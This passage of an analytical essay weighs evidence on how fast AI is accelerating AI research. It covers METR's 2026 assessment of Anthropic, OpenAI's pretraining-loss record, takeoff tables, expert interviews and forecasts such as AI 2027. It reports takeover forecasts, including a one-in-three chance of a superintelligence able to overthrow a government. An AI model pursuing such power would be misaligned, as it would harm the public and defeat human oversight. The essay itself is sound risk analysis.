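The best evidence on the pace of a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

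The measurements of progress use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark can't cover several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The index uses models' scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so an easy test from 2024 and a hard one from 2026 can contribute to the same trend.

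On this scale, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

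The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The scale also has no natural unit, so the researchers have to assume something about how difficulty is distributed before they can compare gains on easy and hard tests. Different assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

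When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic also improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, so some of the later rise may be catching up.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and gradable results, and agents also did best on them in laboratory tests of AI researchers. The pace on open-ended work could be quite different. The estimate could also be too low, since METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, and the index had sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects.

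### How much of the increase comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's compute use was still growing each year, but no faster than before. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

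METR thought causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough as the explanation, but a weaker one against hiring, because a company can keep hiring.

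If Anthropic progresses twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. The research speed-up from AI is then 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2. If the overall pace is 1.3 or 3 times the old one, the same calculation gives 1.2 or 2.1. The true figures would be slightly higher, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period.

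A speed-up of this size for the company requires a much larger one for its researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, writing independently of the assessment, in which she had no part. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total.
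2. Better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, improving software three times as fast takes nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising.

Cotra also allows for a smaller increase in software progress. She guesses that researchers now get about ten times as much done, as if ten days passed at Anthropic for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because large teams are harder to coordinate.

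Her figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the agreement may well be luck. The first two steps would give 2.6 times the labour instead of nine if the overall pace had risen only 1.3-fold, and 25 times if it had tripled. METR considered all of these possible.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the case that AI was the main cause. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledged that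 the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

The acceleration so far comes mainly from AI helping people, so it is self-modification only in the broad sense. Staff told METR that AI contributed much less by working autonomously, although there were signs that this would soon change.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

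Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

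METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

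Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. In its S-1, the filing US law requires before such a sale, it first said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

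Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one, which is sensible if the aim is to have safeguards ready in time, but the two are very different as evidence. The amended filing records what Anthropic's managers expect. They know a great deal that outsiders don't, but the filing contains no new measurement to add to METR's.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure. During pre-training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is lower the more probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For N tokens:

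loss = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)

Developers calculate the loss on text they kept out of training, so that a model can't do well by memorising. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this measure in shared safety limits. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and about 0.91 for GPT-4 (a perplexity of 2.5). A model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics.

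*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate. Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall should slow down instead, because each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before.

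Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to AI automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute.

The earlier rate was also unusually slow. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but mostly through post-training and longer reasoning. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 with a loss similar to GPT-5.5's in 2026. Part of the recent fall therefore only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a bigger model.

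Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can raise the loss per token even if the model is no worse. The 2024 change could have hidden some earlier progress, but it can't explain a fall that began two years later.

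*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) correctly argues that the record of pre-training loss supports the claim in its title. But that record is much harder to convert into a pace of progress. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and a small fall in loss may bring a large new ability or none. Loss falling seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast.

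### A doubled pace and a rising one

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the time until vastly superhuman AI depends mostly on whether the pace keeps rising. The table measures progress in years at the old pace and shows how long ten or thirty years' worth would take, starting when the pace doubles. In the last two rows, the pace changes after every two years' worth of progress.

| What happens to the pace | Ten years' worth | Thirty years' worth |
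|---|---|---|
| Doubles for one year, then returns to normal | 9 years | 29 years |
| Stays at double | 5 years | 15 years |
| Rises steadily: 2, 3, 4, 5 times the old pace | 2.9 years | 4.8 years |
| Keeps doubling: 2, 4, 8, 16 times the old pace | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

With a sustained doubling, a distance of ten years just fits within Kruel's five-year deadline, but a distance of thirty would take much longer. If the pace keeps rising, either distance fits. Even in the last row, the final two years' worth of progress in the first ten takes about three weeks, so the whole transition would take far longer than "days".

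AI must keep getting better at research even for the pace to stay at double. Cotra reasons that faster progress makes ideas harder to find more quickly, so the same amount of AI help would gradually achieve less. If models stopped becoming more useful to researchers, Anthropic would gradually move from the second row towards the first. For the pace to keep rising, AI's contribution must grow faster than the difficulty of the research, which is the condition for acceleration in the growth models.

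*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence for the first link, because two years' worth of progress seems to have added much more labour than he expected. He considers it weaker evidence for the third, because progress also became somewhat easier for reasons unrelated to AI.

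The second link depends on how badly research needs compute for experiments. On the most pessimistic view, extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Anthropic's progress is evidence against that view, as long as its experiment compute didn't also start growing faster. But Davidson thinks compute could plausibly limit progress to several times today's pace, and a doubling of the pace is too small to test this. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, though its view changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way."

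Cotra is more alarmed. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year of her November 2026 post. The last row of the table gives a similar date, with ten years' worth of progress after October 2025 completed in about September 2027.

All four rows begin with the same doubling of pace and differ in what happens next, so one doubling can't show which row is right. Anthropic had completed about two years' worth of progress by October 2026. If the last row is right, its models are now improving four times as fast as they did before October 2025, and will be improving eight times as fast by the spring of 2027. If the index is still rising at about twice the old rate by then, the pace has not kept doubling on that schedule.

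## What experts have predicted

Kruel asked researchers how likely an acceleration was, years before anyone could measure one inside an AI company. His interviews are the most direct record of expert opinion on self-modification, because he asked about it by name and set three deadlines. Only a few respondents gave numbers, and those numbers differed about as much as possible.

| Respondent | Hours | Days | Under five years | Wording |
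|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 5% | 50% | 90% | Earlier |
| Michael Littman | Essentially zero | Essentially zero | 1% | Earlier |
| Abram Demski | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Earlier |
| Abram Demski, if the AI copies itself or gains processing power | 1% | 5% | 90% | Earlier |
| Eray Ozkural | No answer | No answer | 10% | Final |
| Monica Anderson | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | Final |

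The percentages are cumulative, so Nilsson's 90% includes the 50% he gave to "days". The earlier wording was about a "human level AGI" with a fast internet connection reaching "massive superhuman intelligence", while the final wording starts from AI at professional human level.

Other experts answered in words rather than numbers. Richard Loosemore, who worked on general AI, thought a rapid transition to vastly superhuman AI was a "near certainty" unless people had built the AI with "dumb techniques". Hector Levesque, who studied how machines represent knowledge, called the chance "good". The computer scientist Peter Bentley said it wouldn't happen and that the question was rather silly. Schmidhuber answered an even older version of the question, which asked only about a transition within hours or days and allowed the AI to start below human level. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks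 from AI*, he called the probability "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his group's own work, including the Gödel machine, seemed close to achieving it.

For these interviews, Kruel wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by searching for technical terms, and people LessWrong readers suggested. Most hadn't replied when he published Schmidhuber's answers, and a few who had replied asked him not to publish. The interviews are therefore not a poll, since they include only people who were willing to answer. The reasons these people gave are more useful than the average of their numbers would be.

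### The reasons they gave

Michael Littman, who works on reinforcement learning, didn't think that intelligence could be "turbocharged by introspection". He said in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* that a system has to experiment with the world to see what works, because simulation is excellent for proposing solutions but not good enough for evaluating them. He gave a 1% chance of such a jump within five years, since that would at least leave time for some experiments. John Tromp, a computer scientist who bet successfully against Go programs, also expected self-modification to need plenty of interaction with the real world.

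Their objection is weaker for AI research, where an AI can test its ideas inside a data centre, than for biology and engineering, which a vastly superhuman AI would also have to master.

Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of general AI, considered how long it would take people to vastly improve a human brain that had been copied into a computer. He guessed that progress would be fairly slow at first and then speed up, without any sudden explosion. He thought the software would be very hard to improve, because natural selection had probably already found any easy changes, and that the hardware would improve only at the usual rate. He granted that a digital mind could do things a brain can't, such as copy itself, and he thought people should prepare in case he was wrong.

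His argument applies better to a copied brain than to today's AI. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve brains, whereas people have been training large language models for less than a decade and are still finding big improvements. Kevin Korb, another respondent, said his answer depended on how people built human-level AI. If they did it by recording a brain in fine detail, he put the probability of a rapid rise at about zero. If they did it by understanding intelligence, he thought the speed was hard to guess.

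Paul Cohen, who was trying to model the mental development of children, thought the hard part was building an AI that could read and understand what it read. He expected such an AI to become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. It would improve by learning what people had already written down, without needing to redesign itself. Language models are a partial test of this prediction. They have read far more than any person, and by the time of GPT-4 they could discuss most of it competently, but they did not surpass the best experts within months. Cohen could reply that they didn't really understand what they read, but then his prediction is hard to test, because the rapid improvement is the only clear sign of understanding.

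Pei Wang, who was building a general AI system of his own, said that every version of the scenario he had seen relied on wrong or unsupported assumptions, but he didn't list them. He accepted that AI could have better hardware and more knowledge than people and so solve more problems, but he doubted that it could be substantially better "in the principles defining intelligence". Even if he was right about that, Kruel's AI could still become vastly superhuman, because an AI could work on the same principles as people and still outperform every research organisation in the world.

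Hall thought the speed of the climb from human level would depend on when it began. In 1970, all the computers in the world might just have been able to run one human-equivalent program, with no spare capacity for it to improve itself. By 2050, he expected computation to be so cheap that the climb would "probably be trivial". He also thought science and technology depended mostly on experiments and data, which more intelligence wouldn't provide. So he seems to have expected the AI's abilities to grow quickly but its discoveries to come more slowly.

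### How much of the disagreement is about the question

Demski gave two answers, depending on whether the AI could get more hardware, which the question didn't specify. He thought that intelligence combines knowledge with processing power. An AI on fixed hardware could keep learning, but it would soon run short of processing power, and rewriting itself wouldn't provide more. It might become superhuman within five years, though not massively so. When he assumed the AI could copy itself or obtain more computers, his probability of massively superhuman AI within five years rose from near zero to 90%, a change almost as large as the gap between Littman's and Nilsson's estimates.

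The second assumption is the realistic one today, since a company can run many copies of any model it has trained. But copying a model doesn't change it, so Demski's 90% is best read as an answer about how long AI would take to go from professional human level to vastly superhuman, and his near-zero as an answer about whether self-modification alone could get it there.

Nilsson's estimates are high partly because his standard for superhuman intelligence was low. He said he would measure it by his "employment test", which counts how many human jobs a machine can do. On the same test, he had set the threshold for human-level AI at doing about 80% of jobs at least as well as people do. He didn't say what score would count as superhuman, but even a machine with a perfect score might not be far better than the best people. Ozkural set a much higher standard, taking "vastly" to mean a thousand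 times as fast as a person, and gave that a 10% chance. He expected faster computers alone to make an AI run 20 to 30 times as fast as a person after five years. Loosemore also reasoned from faster hardware, but he was nearly certain that AI would become vastly superhuman, because he thought the first improvement after human level could be as simple as a faster clock.

Demski and Uther also asked whether "human-level" meant an AI with an adult's abilities or one that would first need twenty years of education. Demski added twenty years to his answer for the second meaning. The final wording removed this ambiguity and the worst of the disputes about "human level", but not those about hardware or what counts as "vastly".

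Some real disagreement remains. Littman and Orseau would probably still expect slow progress under any reasonable reading of the question, Littman because of the need for experiments and Orseau because good improvements are hard to find. Those are also the two main disputes in the growth models. The respondents' views on speed had little to do with how soon they expected human-level AI. Loosemore gave even odds of it by 2020 and Nilsson by 2050, and both thought a rapid rise likely. Demski's date was 2027, but his main answer put the chance of a rapid rise near zero.

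### Larger surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked a larger group of experts about the same interval, starting from "high-level machine intelligence" that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The median probability that superintelligence would follow was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. As with Kruel's deadlines, the gap between the two periods is wide, so the figures don't distinguish experts who expected four years from those who expected twenty-five. Müller and Bostrom also didn't ask what would cause the transition, so the figures don't show whether experts expected self-modification to drive it.

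AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and the median probability of AI becoming vastly better than people at all professions within two years was again 10%. It also asked them to judge an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. About half thought the argument was more likely wrong than right. This question is closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but progress ten times as fast is not the same as vastly superhuman AI.

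Answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so there is little reason to expect the second milestone 69 years after the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the gap as an effect of framing. Both questions concern arrival dates, which people discuss more often than the time AI would take to go from professional human level to vastly superhuman. There is no reason to think that answers about that interval are less sensitive to wording.

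### The panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

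This is only an arrival date. Because the definition allows no gaps, an expert who answered "2050" might think that Kruel's transition will be over by then in several fields. The Institute also asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that such AI existed, so each answer includes a guess about other people's opinions. Such questions are easy to misreport, and the Institute revised its first report on the panel and its post *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found an error in how it had presented one.

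The panel also compared AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier developments, which gives a rough idea of how much change they expect. On average, the experts gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans. The last two seem the most natural choices if AI were vastly superhuman and widely used by 2040, so most experts apparently don't expect that.

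The panel's experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress on some nearer-term questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

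Similarly, one measure of AI ability rose by more than four-fifths of the amount predicted for the year while the 2026 survey was still open. The Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

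### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

The most detailed forecasts of how long AI would take to go from professional human level to vastly superhuman come from people who expect it to happen quickly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates programming in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December. A month after it was published, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the columnist Ross Douthat that getting to superintelligence from systems not very different from those of the time could take "a year or possibly less". Douthat wrote in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) that he could believe in the final outcome but not in the schedule. He would have bet on five to ten years between a superintelligence designing the best robot plumber and factories producing it in large numbers. Kokotajlo expected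 that to go substantially faster. Douthat's objection was about factories, though, and a superintelligence without them would still be vastly superhuman.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the interval in three steps. For each step, they estimated how long people would take to make the necessary software improvements without AI's help, using the same stock of chips. They also estimated how many times faster AI would make that work at the start and end of the step.

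| Step | Time for people alone (80% range) | Speed-up at the start | Forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | 5 months |

In the second step, a constant speed-up of 25 would turn the 19 years into nine months, and a speed-up of 250 would turn them into four weeks. The speed-up rises from one to the other along the way, which gives about four months. (For the first step, they also allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, so that no time passed at all.)

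Without AI, people would need well over a century to complete the three steps. The forecast allows about 13 months, so AI would have to make software research about a hundred times as fast on average. METR's estimates imply that it was about 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic in October 2026. The final step is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for it, in the last row, runs from a couple of years to a million, and their 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. They later added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

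In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts a slower takeoff. The new model emphasizes research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the old forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only research taste improves. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. The forecast changed mainly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, based on how quickly it has crossed the human range at other skills.

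Lifland then used his judgement to adjust the model's results, because the model left out AI that designs and builds hardware. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would come within a year of coding being fully automated, and a 60% chance that it would come within three years. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best of its kind but trusted its takeoff speeds less than its arrival dates. He expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than new data on the model's settings.

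FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that both men pushed their dates for general AI later during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mostly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. The interval changed much less. Kokotajlo's became slightly shorter in that update, then somewhat longer in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because the model now included the time needed to train a new AI before anyone could use a better method. Another of the project's forecasters thought there could be further unmodelled delays of this kind, so he set a six-month minimum for the takeoff in a quarter of his simulations.

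In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview published that month, Lifland put his median time from automated coding to superintelligence at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. He had earlier given a 60% probability for three years, which implies between 60% and 80% for five. His starting point is probably earlier than Kruel's, since an AI that can do all of a company's programming may not yet be as good as a professional at science. If so, the time to superintelligence would be shorter when measured from Kruel's starting point.

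Lifland also explained why subtracting one median arrival date from another doesn't give the median time between them. His median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches top experts at everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years, because both forecasts have long tails. Suppose the first milestone will take one, two or nine years, with equal chances, and the next will take one, two or nine years more. The median for each stage is two years, but the median for the total is ten, so subtracting would give eight years for the second stage instead of two. Most surveys publish only the dates, so readers can't work out the interval from them.

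### Christiano's slower takeoff

Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow because a crude version of a technology usually comes before an excellent one. He expected that someone would be able to build an AI that does research passably before anyone could build one that does it superbly. The passable AI would already be worth a lot of money, so many companies would compete to improve it. By the time superhuman AI arrived, weaker systems should already have sped up research and transformed the economy. A slow takeoff in his sense therefore means that large effects start earlier and the world gets more warning.

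The usual counterexample to gradual progress is that humans built a civilisation and chimpanzees didn't, although the two species are fairly close biologically. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't been selecting for science or technology, so easy improvements to those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so he thought they were unlikely to overlook improvements that are both large and easy.

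Much of this has held up. Weak and patchy AI came first, people paid for it, and research at Anthropic sped up while its staff still directed the work. None of this looks like a sudden jump from useless to unstoppable AI. His expectation of slower progress has been less accurate, as his lost bet on the Mathematical Olympiad showed. The public has also seen only part of the takeoff, because the strongest models are unreleased and Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

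The economic part of the prediction is more doubtful, because nothing like the four-year doubling of world output in his definition has begun. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing about fourfold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Even that simple extrapolation puts economic transformation several years away.

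Christiano now thinks superhuman AI may come sooner. In lectures in November 2026, published as Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said that AI would probably start improving much faster within a year or two as it automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that AI will be much better than people at almost everything within a year. Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.

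This forecast is for an arrival date, but it also roughly implies how long the transition would take. If today's best models count as professional-level in Kruel's uneven sense, Christiano gives substantial probability to a transition of about a year. That would probably be a fast takeoff by his own definition, unless the economy was slow to respond. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

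### What such forecasts are worth

Forecasters learn how good they are by answering many questions and seeing the results. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain several hundred times can count how often it rained. Nobody has forecast a takeoff and then watched it happen, so a good record on elections or benchmarks is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting takeoffs. There is also no agreement about what to compare a takeoff with. The history of chess programs suggests it would take decades, while AlphaZero's training run suggests hours.

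The forecasts scored so far are about the pace of AI progress, and they have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding. *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast. By its authors' own grading, events had moved at about 70% to 90% of its predicted pace by August 2026. This record favours people who expect rapid progress over those who expect it to take most of the century. It isn't evidence for any particular length of time between professional human level and vastly superhuman AI, because correctly predicting when coding agents would become useful doesn't test the step for which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a range of up to a million years.

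Recent forecasts also rely on much of the same evidence, so agreement among them adds little to it. In November 2026, METR's report on Anthropic led several prominent people and the AI Futures Project to bring their predicted dates forward. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought most of these changes were in the right direction but months overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. He put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which he presented as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project.

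Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Most people who spend years modelling a takeoff do so because they think a fast one is likely enough to worry about. Lifland said that slower takeoffs are harder to analyse and feel less pressing, because people could deal with them later. A general survey has the opposite problem, because many respondents have hardly thought about takeoff speed and may answer from a feeling that big changes take a long time.

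A forecast is more useful if people can check parts of it early. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast of a one-year takeoff requires AI to speed up research fivefold when it has automated coding and 25-fold when it matches the best AI researchers. If AI reaches either milestone and the speed-up is still around twofold, a one-year takeoff will look much less likely, even before anyone has seen a superintelligence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff either way within a year. METR's assessment, which appeared eleven months later, bears on the research speed-up.
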